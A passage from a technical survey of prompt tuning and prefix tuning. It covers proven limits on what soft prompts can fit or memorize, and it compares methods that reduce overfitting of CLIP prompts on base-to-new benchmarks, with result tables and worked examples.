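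The prompts can also be impractically long. For vectors with nine entries, the smallest case the 2024 theorem covers, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the prefix length by about $10^{114}$. If the transformer's weights were trained instead, halving the error would multiply the number of parameters by about 256. Petrov and colleagues point out that their bound may be far from the best possible. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that another published construction would need a prompt of more than $10^{10^{640}}$ numbers to memorize two short examples.

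Some evidence suggests that soft prompts can produce a wider range of outputs from a real model than text prompts can. When Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt, it produced 24,426 different continuations. By varying a single soft vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences without searching exhaustively. This shows that changing one vector can produce many outputs, but not that a single vector can make the model respond correctly to many different inputs.

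### Two examples that no prompt can fit

For a single-layer transformer that meets certain conditions, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also constructed a dataset of two examples and proved that no soft prompt, however long, can fit it. Each example has two tokens. The second token is the same in both, but the correct output at that position is different.

In a simplified case with single numbers, suppose that attention at the shared token originally outputs +1 in one example and −1 in the other, and that the task requires +2 and −2. The token has the same query in both examples, so it takes the same average value $u$ from the prompt. Each new output is a weighted average of the old output and $u$, so it must lie between them. Moving from +1 to +2 requires $u$ to be greater than 2, and moving from −1 to −2 requires it to be less than −2, so no prompt can do both. Doubling the value matrix would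 produce both required outputs.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues tested their construction on three such datasets, using vectors of ten numbers. Beyond a certain prompt length, adding more vectors stopped reducing the error. Training the feedforward network or applying a small LoRA update to it brought the error almost to zero.

They also proved that, again with one layer and $n$ smaller than the vector width, some datasets of $n$ examples require at least $n$ prompt vectors to memorize them. LoRA can memorize $n$ examples with a number of parameters proportional to $n$, but the theorem doesn't show that prompts always need more parameters than LoRA.

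One of the conditions is that the attention matrices have full rank, meaning they lose no information about their input. Meyer and colleagues call this unrealistic, because each head in BERT-base reduces vectors of 768 numbers to 64. They proved similar limits without this condition for one layer with several heads, including when the outputs only need to be approximately right.

For deeper models, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues have a weaker result. If every attention block and feedforward block shrinks the differences between its inputs, the whole transformer never maps two different inputs to exactly the same output. No prompt that keeps the model under this condition can fit a dataset where two inputs share an output. This matters little for classification, because two reviews can both get the label "positive" without having identical output vectors. A prompt with very large values can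 also break the condition. When they trained a soft prompt for LLaMA, the size of its vectors kept growing until the loss stopped falling.

### How much can a prompt memorize?

Meyer and colleagues proved that the number of arbitrary examples a prompt can reliably make a frozen transformer memorize grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. This limit applies to transformers of any depth and with any weights, as long as the input and prompt vectors stay within a bounded size.

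The proof compares the number of distinguishable prompts with the number of possible combinations of answers. Almost identical prompts produce almost identical outputs, so only a finite number of prompts are noticeably different. Suppose that each prompt vector has 1,000 distinguishable settings and each answer has 10 possible values. A prompt of 100 vectors then has $1{,}000^{100} = 10^{300}$ settings, while 400 answers have $10^{400}$ possible combinations. The prompt can therefore produce at most one in $10^{100}$ of those combinations. Doubling the prompt's length only doubles the upper limit on how many answers it can determine.

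An answer in the theorem is a full output vector, which contains much more information than a label. With only two possible answers per example, the same $10^{300}$ settings would be enough for 996 arbitrary labels. The theorem also concerns arbitrary answers, whereas useful tasks follow rules. A prompt that brings out a model's ability to judge sentiment can label millions of reviews without memorizing any of them.

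Meyer and colleagues also proved that memorization is limited no matter how long the prompt is. Attention takes weighted averages, so in a very long prompt the proportions of different vectors matter more than their number, and a model can distinguish only finitely many sets of proportions. The limit is extremely high, at roughly $(2Lr)^d$ examples, where $d$ is the vector width, $r$ is the maximum vector size and $L$ measures how strongly the model can amplify differences. With BERT's width of 768, an $r$ of 30 and an $L$ of only 1, that is more than $10^{1{,}300}$. The theorem is important in principle but has little bearing on prompts of ordinary length.

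The following table compares the assumptions behind these results.

| Result | Number of layers | Assumptions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| A prefix preserves attention ratios (Petrov and colleagues, 2023) | One layer at a time, with its inputs held fixed | Any weights |
| Prompts can approximate any function in a large class (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues) | Many | Weights built for the purpose |
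| Prefixes can approximate any continuous function (Petrov and colleagues, 2024) | One for single vectors, $T+2$ for sequences | Weights built for the purpose |
| Two examples that no prompt can fit (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues) | One | Full-rank attention matrices and a condition on the feedforward network |
| Different inputs never share an output (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues) | Any number | Every block shrinks differences |
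| Memorization is limited (Meyer and colleagues) | Any number | Any weights, but bounded vectors |

### Which tasks can a prompt reach?

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, approach the question through probability instead of the structure of attention. A model pretrained on text from many different tasks doesn't know at first which task it is facing. In the ideal case, it behaves like a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a probability for each task and updates these probabilities as it reads. Its prediction for the next token $x_n$ is an average over the possible tasks $\tau$:

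$$P(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\,P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\,d\tau$$

A prompt acts as extra evidence about the task. If the target is one task that pretraining covered, a long enough text prompt can identify it with practical certainty. A prompt may fail if the target mixes several tasks or requires behavior unlike anything in pretraining.

Genewein and colleagues tested this by pretraining small networks, including a transformer with one attention layer, on flips of coins whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the ideal prediction for heads is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. To adapt this predictor to a coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time, one could put 1,000 flips with 200 heads before the real sequence. The prediction would start at 201/1,002, or about 0.2, and hardly change afterwards.

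A soft prompt of six vectors made the transformer predict this coin optimally, and none of the 64 possible sequences of six real flips did as well. Soft prompts can put the network into internal states that no real sequence of that length would produce.

The harder target was a mixture of two coins, one with a 20 percent chance of heads and the other with an 80 percent chance. Each sequence came from one of them, with equal probability. After six heads and four tails, the 80 percent coin is 16 times as likely as the other, so the best prediction for heads is 0.76. The pretrained predictor would give 0.58. To correct this, the prompt would have to rule out all the coins in between, but no sequence of flips is evidence that a coin is one of those two. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would only be evidence for a fair coin.

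As predicted, no prompt reached the best possible performance on the mixture. Soft prompts helped somewhat, but even lengthening them from 6 to 25 vectors didn't make the predictions optimal. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both did. This is good evidence for the theory, because the target mixture was simple and both of its coins had been possible during pretraining.

However, the Bayesian account doesn't fully describe soft prompts. Genewein and colleagues also trained soft prompts for an untrained transformer with random weights. The prompts made it predict coin flips surprisingly well, though not optimally, and performance fell quickly on sequences longer than the 50 flips used to train the prompts. A soft prompt can therefore sometimes produce useful behavior from the computations a network already performs, even when the network has learned no skill for the prompt to select.

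### Do the prefix and the input compete?

The formula for a single layer also suggests that a prefix can have a strong influence only by reducing the influence of the input. Wang, Chen and colleagues believe this trade-off is the main reason prefix tuning does badly on recent language models.

If every position had the same attention score, a prefix of 32 positions would receive half the attention with an input of 32 tokens, but only 1 percent with an input of 3,200. If the prefix and input differed greatly in length, the longer one could therefore leave the other with little influence. Training can raise or lower the prefix's scores, so its share doesn't depend on length alone, but the same prefix still has to work for inputs of different lengths.

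Text prompts may have a similar problem. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that when a text prompt is much longer than the task, the model with high probability gives the same answer to all queries with the same length and last token. They also proved that prompts much shorter than the task add little, and that prompts whose length is proportional to the task's can avoid both problems.

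To remove the competition, Wang, Chen and colleagues moved the prefix out of the softmax. Their method, PrefixMemory-Tuning, leaves the original attention output at full strength and adds a separate term:

$$o'_i = o_i + \phi(q_i)^\top M$$

Here $q_i$ is the query, $\phi$ is a simple fixed function and $M$ is a trained matrix. The comparison with other methods used two chat models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 3 billion, and only one training example per class. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five trials.

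| Dataset and model | Prefix tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions, Llama 2 | 5.6 | 36.2 | 32.7 | 45.2 |
| GoEmotions, Qwen2.5 | 21.2 | 26.8 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| DBpedia, Llama 2 | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| DBpedia, Qwen2.5 | 82.0 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 96.9 |
| BigBench, Llama 2 | 21.3 | 67.4 | 38.8 | 71.2 |
| BigBench, Qwen2.5 | 52.0 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 76.6 |
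| Average | 40.6 | 61.9 | 60.6 | 70.0 |

PrefixMemory-Tuning beat ordinary prefix tuning by 29 points on average, and LoRA by 8. This fits the diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because the method changes two things. It stops the prefix from competing with the input, and it replaces the prefix's value vectors with a matrix that can add a much wider variety of vectors. The gain could come mostly from the added flexibility. Unlike ordinary soft prompts, PrefixMemory-Tuning also adds a new operation to the attention layers.

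## Why do learned prompts overfit, and what reduces it?

A soft prompt can overfit even though it is small and can memorize only a limited number of examples. A CoOp prompt of four vectors, with 2,048 parameters, makes CLIP much better at recognizing the classes in the prompt's training data and much worse at recognizing others. Several later methods keep most of the improvement and avoid the decline on other classes, mainly by holding CLIP's outputs close to those it produces without the prompt.

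The prompt is tiny compared with CLIP, but it can still be large for its training data. With 16 images for each of five kinds of satellite scene, there are 80 training images, and the prompt has about 26 numbers per image. All classes share the prompt, so even a small adjustment for these five also moves the vectors of every other class. The training loss doesn't measure the effect on those other classes.

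### The base-to-new test

Zhou and colleagues introduced the standard test of this problem in their 2022 paper on CoCoOp. For each of 11 datasets, they divided the classes into two equal groups, called base and new, and trained a prompt on 16 images of each base class. They tested the prompt on other images from each group separately. For the new classes, the trained prompt goes in front of class names that weren't in the training data, and CLIP chooses only among those names. In SUN397, a dataset of scenes, "cathedral" is a base class and "wind farm" is a new one.

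The harmonic mean $H$ combines the base accuracy $B$ and the new accuracy $N$, and it is high only when both are high:

$$H = \frac{2BN}{B+N}$$

CoOp averaged 82.69 percent on base classes and 63.22 percent on new ones, so its harmonic mean is $2 \times 82.69 \times 63.22 / (82.69 + 63.22) = 71.66$. Zero-shot CLIP averaged 69.34 and 74.22 percent, for a harmonic mean of 71.70. Training the prompt raised the base-class average by 13 points and lowered the new-class average by 11, leaving the harmonic mean almost unchanged.

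CoOp did worse than zero-shot CLIP on the new classes of all 11 datasets. The accuracy drop ranged from 0.3 points on ImageNet to 21.5 points on UCF101, a dataset of human actions. On Flowers102, CoOp raised accuracy on the base classes from 72.1 to 97.6 percent but lowered it on the new classes from 77.8 to 59.7 percent. Training on ImageNet's 500 base classes may have kept the prompt general, although CoOp lost only 2 points on OxfordPets, which has far fewer classes.

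A system may have to recognize old and new classes together. When Zhou and colleagues had CLIP choose among all the classes in a dataset, its accuracy averaged 65.2 percent without a trained prompt, 65.6 percent with CoOp and 69.1 percent with CoCoOp. A CoOp prompt would therefore be of little use to someone who expected to double the number of classes later.

CoOp's prompts generally do well on new photos of the base classes but fail when the classes change. Researchers call this failure overfitting, although the term usually refers to poor performance on new examples of the same classes.

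The number of parameters isn't the main cause of overfitting. On the new classes of ImageNet, CoCoOp scored 70.4 percent, while a 60-vector CoOp prompt with about as many parameters scored 65.3 percent and a four-vector CoOp prompt scored 67.9 percent.

### What changes during training?

In *Understanding and Mitigating Overfitting in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that CoOp also overfits in the usual sense. On Caltech101, its accuracy on test images of the base classes rose for about 10 passes through the training data, then fell until training ended at 50. Accuracy on new classes fell throughout. The training loss kept improving, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem. Stopping at the right time would require extra labelled images, which are scarce in few-shot learning.

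To see what changed during training, researchers saved the prompt after every pass and looked for the directions in which it had moved the most. One direction accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the first 10 passes, and a different direction accounted for about the same share in the last 20. The two directions were nearly at right angles, with a dot product between −0.06 and −0.01 on four datasets, where 1 would mean they were identical.

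That result is weak evidence by itself, because the prompt has 8,192 numbers and two random directions in that space would typically have a dot product of about ±0.01. A follow-up experiment on Caltech101, with one image per class, is more informative. Ma, Liu and colleagues trained the prompt twice more from the same starting point. When they let it move only in the early directions, test accuracy on the base classes rose and stayed high. When they let it move only in the late directions, accuracy rose and then fell, much as in ordinary training.

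They conclude that CoOp first learns features that generalize and later learns misleading ones. The experiment is evidence that early and late training differ, but it doesn't identify the features.

Their remedy, Subspace Prompt Tuning, uses the early directions in three steps:

1. Train a prompt in the ordinary way and save it after every pass.
2. Find the main directions in which it moved during the early passes, and make them the rows of a matrix $U$.
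3. Start again from the same initial prompt $v$, and remove from each gradient everything outside those directions:

$$v \leftarrow v - \eta\,U^\top U\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v}$$

If the prompt had only two numbers and the early direction were (1, 0), a gradient of (0.3, 0.8) would become (0.3, 0). With four images per class, Ma, Liu and colleagues kept 10 directions, so the second run in effect adjusted 10 numbers instead of 8,192.

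They tested the method with a ResNet-50 image encoder and four images per class. CoOp averaged 72.1 percent on base classes and 58.8 percent on new ones, and the projection raised these to 72.6 and 62.3 percent. Zero-shot CLIP reached 69.1 percent on the new classes, so the projection recovered only about a third of the accuracy CoOp had lost on them. Learning misleading features late in training therefore seems to explain only part of the problem.

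The projection also depends on knowing when the early stage ends. Ma, Liu and colleagues treated the whole training run as the early stage for two datasets where they had seen no overfitting. Someone without spare labelled images couldn't make that exception, because they couldn't check for overfitting.

Adding a second loss brought accuracy on new classes to 66.9 percent, closer to that of zero-shot CLIP. This loss keeps the vectors for the new class names close to the vectors that 80 handwritten templates produce. It requires the new classes' names during training, which most other methods in this test don't use.

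Ding, Gao and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation in *LPT*. They mapped the image regions that most influence CoOp and zero-shot CLIP, and found that CoOp concentrates on fine details such as a cat's face, while CLIP uses more of the animal. Because CoOp leaves the image encoder unchanged, the difference must come from how the class vectors weigh the image's features. During training, their method hides the regions where CLIP's attention is highest, so that the prompt has to rely on overall shape. It also constrains the model's features and outputs to keep the same overall structure as CLIP's, so its good results can't be credited to the hiding alone.

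### Conditioning the prompt on the image

Zhou and colleagues compare CoCoOp's image-dependent prompts to captions because they can describe each image instead of serving a fixed set of classes. CoCoOp averaged 71.7 percent accuracy on new classes, 8.5 points above CoOp, and was only 2.2 points below CoOp on base classes. It was still less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on the new classes of seven datasets.

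Some of that improvement may come from shorter training. CoOp trains for 200 passes by default and CoCoOp for only 10, as Zang, Goh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming the Pitfalls of Vision-Language Model Finetuning for OOD Generalization*. CoOp's accuracy on new classes tends to fall as training continues, so the comparison favours CoCoOp. The improvement also depends on the setup. Ma, Liu and colleagues found that CoCoOp beat CoOp by only 1.7 points on new classes when both used ResNet-50 and four images per class.

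### Staying close to zero-shot CLIP

Handwritten prompts do well on new classes, so another approach is to penalize a learned prompt for moving the class vectors away from the handwritten ones. *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of this kind, called KgCoOp. If $w_k$ is the vector that the learned prompt gives class $k$, $w_k^0$ is the vector from the handwritten prompt, and there are $C$ base classes, a penalty of this type is

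$$\mathcal{R} = 1 - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\cos(w_k, w_k^0)$$

Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\mathcal{R}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty $\mathcal{R}$. For two classes with cosines of 0.9 and 0.7, the penalty is 0.2. The penalty covers only base classes, but it also limits how far the vectors for new classes move because all classes share the same context. KgCoOp averaged 80.7 percent accuracy on base classes and 73.6 percent on new ones, nearly eliminating CoOp's drop in accuracy on new classes while keeping most of its gain on base classes.

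Khattak, Wasim and colleagues (2023), in *Self-regulating Prompts*, applied the idea to prompts in both encoders. Their method, PromptSRC, trains four vectors in each encoder at each of the first nine layers, and runs every training image through CLIP with and without them. Three additions to ordinary training keep the two versions similar:

- **Matching CLIP's outputs.** Extra losses penalize differences between the two image vectors, between the two text vectors for each class, and between the two sets of predicted probabilities.
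- **Averaging over training.** The final prompt is a weighted average of the prompts from all 20 passes. The middle passes count most, because early prompts are immature and late ones are too specialized.
- **Using more handwritten text.** The target vector for each class is an average over 60 handwritten templates instead of one.

Without these additions, the prompts averaged 84.2 percent accuracy on base classes and 71.8 percent on new ones. Matching CLIP's outputs raised accuracy on new classes to 75.4 percent, then averaging over training raised it to 75.7, and finally the extra templates raised it to 76.1. Base accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of where it started. This is good evidence that a prompt can learn the base classes without damaging CLIP's performance on others. The additions made training about 9 percent longer, and the finished model runs as fast as before.

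A handwritten target can include more than the class name. Sang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation*, argue that a class name alone gives CLIP few visual clues. For satellite images, they wrote several phrases for each class, such as "dense tree canopy" for "forest", and kept the learned class vectors close to the average vector of those phrases. This raised the harmonic mean by 2.9 points over CoOp. For textures and pets, they used generic phrases, such as the class name followed by "texture", and the harmonic mean changed by +0.6 and −0.1 points. Specific descriptions may help more than generic ones, but the two kinds were tested on different datasets. Sang and colleagues also divided the classes in their own way, so their scores aren't comparable with those of other methods.

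### Filtering the gradients

A penalty adds a second gradient to the one from the labels. ProGrad instead uses zero-shot CLIP's predictions to select which parts of the labels' gradient to keep. Sang and colleagues describe it as avoiding updates that conflict with CLIP's pretrained knowledge.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the classification loss, and let $g_0$ be the gradient of a loss that measures disagreement with zero-shot CLIP. If the dot product of the two is positive or zero, a small step that improves classification doesn't increase the disagreement, and the update can use $g$ unchanged. If it is negative, the basic form of this technique removes the conflicting part:

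$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot g_0}{\lVert g_0 \rVert^2}\,g_0$$

For example, if $g$ is (1, −1) and $g_0$ is (0, 1), their dot product is −1 and the filtered gradient is (1, 0). The prompt can still learn from the labels in the direction that doesn't conflict. Subspace Prompt Tuning also projects gradients, but it takes its directions from the prompt's early training instead of CLIP's predictions.

*Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization* reports that ProGrad does better than KgCoOp on base classes and worse on new ones. That seems plausible, because ProGrad's filter acts only when the two gradients conflict, whereas KgCoOp's penalty constantly pulls the prompt towards the handwritten one.

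### Synthesizing features for unknown classes

Ordinary training gives the prompt no examples of new classes. Zang and colleagues make artificial ones with a method called OGEN, which produces image vectors instead of pictures. To represent a raccoon, it might combine the vectors of cats and bears:

1. The text encoder turns the name "raccoon" into a vector $w$.
2. OGEN finds the three known classes whose text vectors are most similar to $w$, and picks one random training image from each.
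3. An attention layer uses $w$ as the query, the three classes' text vectors as keys, and the three image vectors as values.
4. OGEN adds the result to a version of $w$ that a small network has converted into an image vector, and rescales the sum.

The prompt then trains on real and artificial vectors together, with both known and unknown classes as possible answers. To train the generator, the method splits the training classes and treats some as unknown. A further loss reduces overfitting in the generator by keeping its effect on predictions close to that of an average of its recent versions.

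OGEN raised CoOp's accuracy on new classes from 63.2 to 69.5 percent and its base accuracy from 82.7 to 83.5 percent. Nearly all of the improvement on new classes came from the generator. A version that converted class names directly into image vectors, without using any known images, reached only 64.1 percent. In one experiment, replacing the three most similar classes with three random ones lowered accuracy on new classes from 69.0 to 68.3 percent, which is within the variation between runs. The generator therefore seems to benefit mostly from having real image vectors to work with, and only slightly from using similar classes, such as cats or bears for a raccoon.

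OGEN helps less when a method already limits overfitting. It raised PromptSRC's accuracy on new classes by 0.8 points and lowered its accuracy on base classes by 0.1. Even with OGEN, CoOp was almost 5 points less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on new classes.

### Separate prompts for the two goals

Marouf, Oublal and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, argue that one prompt can't fully serve two goals. They trained prompts on both a classification loss and a KgCoOp-style penalty, then measured the gradient of each. The two gradients pointed in opposing directions in all eight cases, across four datasets and two starting methods.

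That finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because when training has fully converged on a weighted sum of two losses, their gradients must cancel and so point in exactly opposite directions, even if the compromise is a good one. The better evidence is that the researchers tried seven other losses for a single prompt, and none clearly did better than adjusting the strength of the original penalty.

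Decoupled Mode Connectivity starts from a trained prompt and makes two copies. It trains one mainly to classify the base classes and the other to stay close to the handwritten prompt. If $f_{\text{spec}}$ and $f_{\text{gen}}$ are the class vectors that the specialized and general prompts produce, the final class vectors are

$$f = f_{\text{gen}} + \alpha\,(f_{\text{spec}} - f_{\text{gen}})$$

rescaled to length 1. With $\alpha$ set to 0.2, the mixture is 80 percent general and 20 percent specialized. Two independently trained prompts might not mix well, so each training step also picks a random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and trains both prompts to make that mixture classify the base classes correctly. The program can compute the final class vectors once, so using two prompts takes no more time per image than using one.

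The baseline, MergeTune, continues training a single prompt with similar losses. Starting from CoOp, the two prompts reached an average harmonic mean of 77.2, compared with 76.5 for MergeTune. Starting from KgCoOp, they reached 76.8, compared with 76.4 for MergeTune, but 76.8 is about the same as KgCoOp's published result without any further training. Extra parameters don't explain the gain. When the researchers removed the penalty that keeps one prompt general, the two prompts became almost identical and did worse than MergeTune on all four datasets tested.

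Splitting the goals therefore appears to help a little, but PromptSRC did better with a single set of prompts. Its average harmonic mean, calculated the same way, is 79.8. PromptSRC also trains vectors in the image encoder, so its higher score doesn't show that its penalty is better.

### How much of the progress is real?

The table compares methods that used the same 11 datasets, the same image encoder (ViT-B/16) and 16 images per base class. It adds *ProCAP* (Abbas, Daneshfar and Abdar, 2026), which links prompts in the two encoders with attention and trains them with random noise to limit overfitting. Each harmonic mean is calculated from the average base and new accuracies. The table omits Decoupled Mode Connectivity because Marouf and colleagues instead averaged the harmonic means of the individual datasets.

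| Method | Passes through the data | Base | New | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 0 | 69.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |
| CoOp | 200 | 82.7 | 63.2 | 71.7 |
| CoCoOp | 10 | 80.5 | 71.7 | 75.8 |
| CoOp with OGEN | 200 | 83.5 | 69.5 | 75.9 |
| KgCoOp | 100 | 80.7 | 73.6 | 77.0 |
| KgCoOp with OGEN | 100 | 81.3 | 75.7 | 78.4 |
| MaPLe | 5 | 82.3 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| PromptSRC | 20 | 84.3 | 76.1 | 80.0 |
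| PromptSRC with OGEN | 20 | 84.2 | 76.9 | 80.3 |
| LPT | 20 | 85.1 | 77.6 | 81.2 |
| ProCAP | 50 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 81.3 |

The best methods score about 14 points higher than CoOp on new classes and slightly higher on base classes, and this improvement is almost certainly real. Compared with zero-shot CLIP, they gain 16 points on base classes but only about 3 on new ones, so most of their improvement over CoOp on new classes comes from avoiding the accuracy loss that CoOp causes there.

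Some of the improvement over CoOp may come from less training, since CoOp trains for 40 times as many passes as MaPLe. Shorter training isn't a complete solution, because Khattak, Wasim and colleagues found that it lowers accuracy on the base classes, and Zang and colleagues had trouble finding any point in CoOp's training where accuracy was good on both base and new classes. Still, a fairer comparison would show how each method's results change with the length of training.

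Differences between recent methods are harder to trust. ProCAP's accuracy on new classes is 1.5 points higher than PromptSRC's, but about 1 of those points comes from EuroSAT alone, where ProCAP scored 84.7 percent and PromptSRC 73.9 percent. EuroSAT has only five new classes, so one class can change the result considerably. Marouf and colleagues found that the harmonic mean on EuroSAT had a standard deviation of about 4 points between runs. ProCAP also starts from a prompt written for satellite photos. On the 500 new classes of ImageNet, ProCAP scored 70.0 percent and PromptSRC 70.7 percent.

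Variation between runs can also make small gains appear by luck. *Modular Prompt Learning Improves Vision-Language Models* (2025) used six runs because the results varied so much, and reported an average gain of 0.7 points on new classes over the best earlier method. With CoOp, Marouf and colleagues got an average harmonic mean of 77.2 across three runs, but 79.0 when they used the best run for each dataset. A small part of that difference comes from how they averaged the scores, but the rest is larger than many gains that researchers report for new methods.

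Researchers have also used the same 11 datasets since CoOp, which makes it easy to choose designs that happen to suit those datasets. Marouf and colleagues, for example, set $\alpha$ using two datasets that also count towards their final average. They checked the fixed value on eight other datasets, where it was on average only 0.2 points worse than the best value for each. Few methods get such a check, and entirely new datasets would be a stronger test.

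The word "new" can also be misleading, because the new classes are missing from the prompt's training data but many may have been in CLIP's pretraining data. CLIP's 74 percent accuracy on them without further training suggests that it can already recognize most of them. The test therefore measures how well a prompt preserves and brings out what CLIP learned in pretraining. None of these comparisons shows how a prompt would affect performance on categories absent from that pretraining.

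The zero-shot baseline also has an advantage. Zhou and colleagues note that CLIP's developers tuned its handwritten prompts using all the classes in the test data, including those this test treats as new. Prompts written without that information might do worse, which would make learned prompts look better by comparison.

In a harder version of the test, a prompt trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes is used on the other 10 datasets without further training. Zero-shot CLIP, which uses handwritten prompts, averages 65.2 percent on them, according to Ding and colleagues. CoOp averages 63.9 percent, CoCoOp 65.7, PromptSRC 65.8, LPT 67.3 and ProCAP 70.0. ProCAP's lead is large, but most of the methods do at best slightly better than handwritten prompts on datasets they weren't trained on.

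## Does prompt tuning degrade a model's representations?

Deleting a soft prompt restores the original model exactly, so prompt tuning can't degrade the stored weights. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a study of soft prompts for vision-language models, calls this "zero forgetting by construction" and contrasts it with LoRA. But LoRA's matrices can also be removed if they are stored separately.

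While a prompt is in use, the model computes different vectors for the same input. A prompt must change these vectors to have any effect, so the change alone doesn't mean the representations have degraded. They have degraded only if they work less well than before for other purposes, such as classifying drawings when the prompt was trained on photos. Prompts seem to preserve more of what a model learned in pretraining than full fine-tuning does, but simple prompts for CLIP often make it far too confident about classes outside the prompt's training data.

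### Why accuracy on the trained task can't reveal damage

Accuracy measures how often the correct class gets the highest score. It doesn't measure the margin over the other classes, or how the model handles classes that aren't among the options or images unlike those in the test. A classifier that is right 80 times out of 100 has 80 percent accuracy whether its average confidence is 80 percent or 99 percent.

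In *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and Wei (2024) show that prompts with similar accuracy on base classes can differ greatly in calibration on new classes. They trained ordinary CoOp prompts, and also CoOp prompts with an extra loss that kept the vectors for nouns outside the training classes close to where zero-shot CLIP puts them. Averaged over 11 datasets, the two kinds of prompt had almost the same accuracy on base classes, 83.0 and 83.2 percent. On new classes, the ordinary prompts had a calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) of 14.6 percent, compared with 6.5 percent for the prompts trained with the extra loss.

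### Measuring the vectors directly

In *Preserving Pre-trained Representation Space*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied models that caption images and answer questions about them. For each text, they took the vectors from the model's last layer, one per token, and used singular value decomposition to find the independent directions along which those vectors extend. Each direction has a singular value that measures its importance. Their "effective rank" is the share of directions needed to reach 90 percent of the sum of the singular values. For example, singular values of 6, 3 and 1 give an effective rank of 67 percent, because the first two of the three directions are enough, while 9, 0.5 and 0.5 give 33 percent.

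In BLIP-2, the effective rank was 68.2 percent before adaptation and stayed there with prefix tuning, but fell to 52.0 percent with LoRA and 47.0 percent with full fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues think the lost directions carried detail. For one picture, the fully fine-tuned model produced "an old stove sitting on the side of the road", while the prefix-tuned model's output also mentioned the words written there.

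This is good evidence that prefix tuning leaves the vectors as varied as before, but they may still have changed, because they could all turn to new directions without lowering the rank. A lower rank also isn't always harmful. On questions about images, BLIP-2 scored 74.9 percent after full fine-tuning and only 30.1 percent with prefix tuning, so prefix tuning may preserve more partly because it learns less. But a model can keep its rank and still perform well. In another model, VinVL, prefix tuning followed by full fine-tuning kept the original effective rank and produced better captions than full fine-tuning alone.

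*Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold* (2026) finds the main directions in which CLIP's pretrained features vary and tests whether a prompt moves the features away from them. It treats this drift as a sign that the prompt may overfit to quirks of its dataset. *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge* (2025) compares the cosine similarities between classes and reports that learned prompts lose subtle distinctions that handwritten prompts preserve.

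### Transfer to other text datasets

If a model's representations are still generally useful, a prompt trained on one dataset should also work on similar datasets from other sources. Lester and colleagues tested this by training on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and testing on six other question-answering datasets without further training. They did the same for detecting paraphrases, using QQP, which has pairs of questions from the website Quora, and MRPC, which has sentences from the news. For question answering, F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

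| Trained on | Tested on | Measure | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | SQuAD | F1 | 94.9 | 94.8 | −0.1 |
| SQuAD | TextbookQA (textbooks) | F1 | 54.3 | 66.8 | +12.5 |
| SQuAD | BioASQ (biomedicine) | F1 | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| SQuAD | RACE (exams) | F1 | 59.8 | 60.7 | +0.9 |
| SQuAD | RE (Wikipedia) | F1 | 88.4 | 88.8 | +0.4 |
| SQuAD | DuoRC (films) | F1 | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
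| SQuAD | DROP (Wikipedia) | F1 | 68.9 | 67.1 | −1.8 |
| QQP | MRPC | Accuracy | 73.1 | 76.3 | +3.2 |
| QQP | MRPC | F1 | 81.2 | 84.3 | +3.1 |
| MRPC | QQP | Accuracy | 74.9 | 75.4 | +0.5 |
| MRPC | QQP | F1 | 70.9 | 69.7 | −1.2 |

The two methods were almost equal on SQuAD itself, so the large gap on TextbookQA is another difference that didn't show up on the trained task. Lester and colleagues suggest that a frozen model is less able to memorize particular words and misleading patterns in its training data. They also note that prompt tuning's advantage tended to be larger when the new text was less like SQuAD.

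However, the advantage depends heavily on one dataset. Prompt tuning averaged 2 points higher than full fine-tuning across all six question-answering tests, but without TextbookQA the averages are 72.7 for prompt tuning and 72.8 for full fine-tuning. The pattern with unfamiliar text isn't consistent either, since full fine-tuning did better on DuoRC, which is about films. Lester and colleagues compared prompt tuning only with full fine-tuning, so their results suggest that prompt tuning does less damage but can't show that it does none.

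### Do CLIP prompts mostly add an offset?

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Multi-modal Prompts of the Pre-trained Vision-Language Model*, tested two explanations of how prompts in both of CLIP's encoders improve accuracy. The prompts might direct attention to the object in the picture, or they might add much the same information to every input from a dataset.

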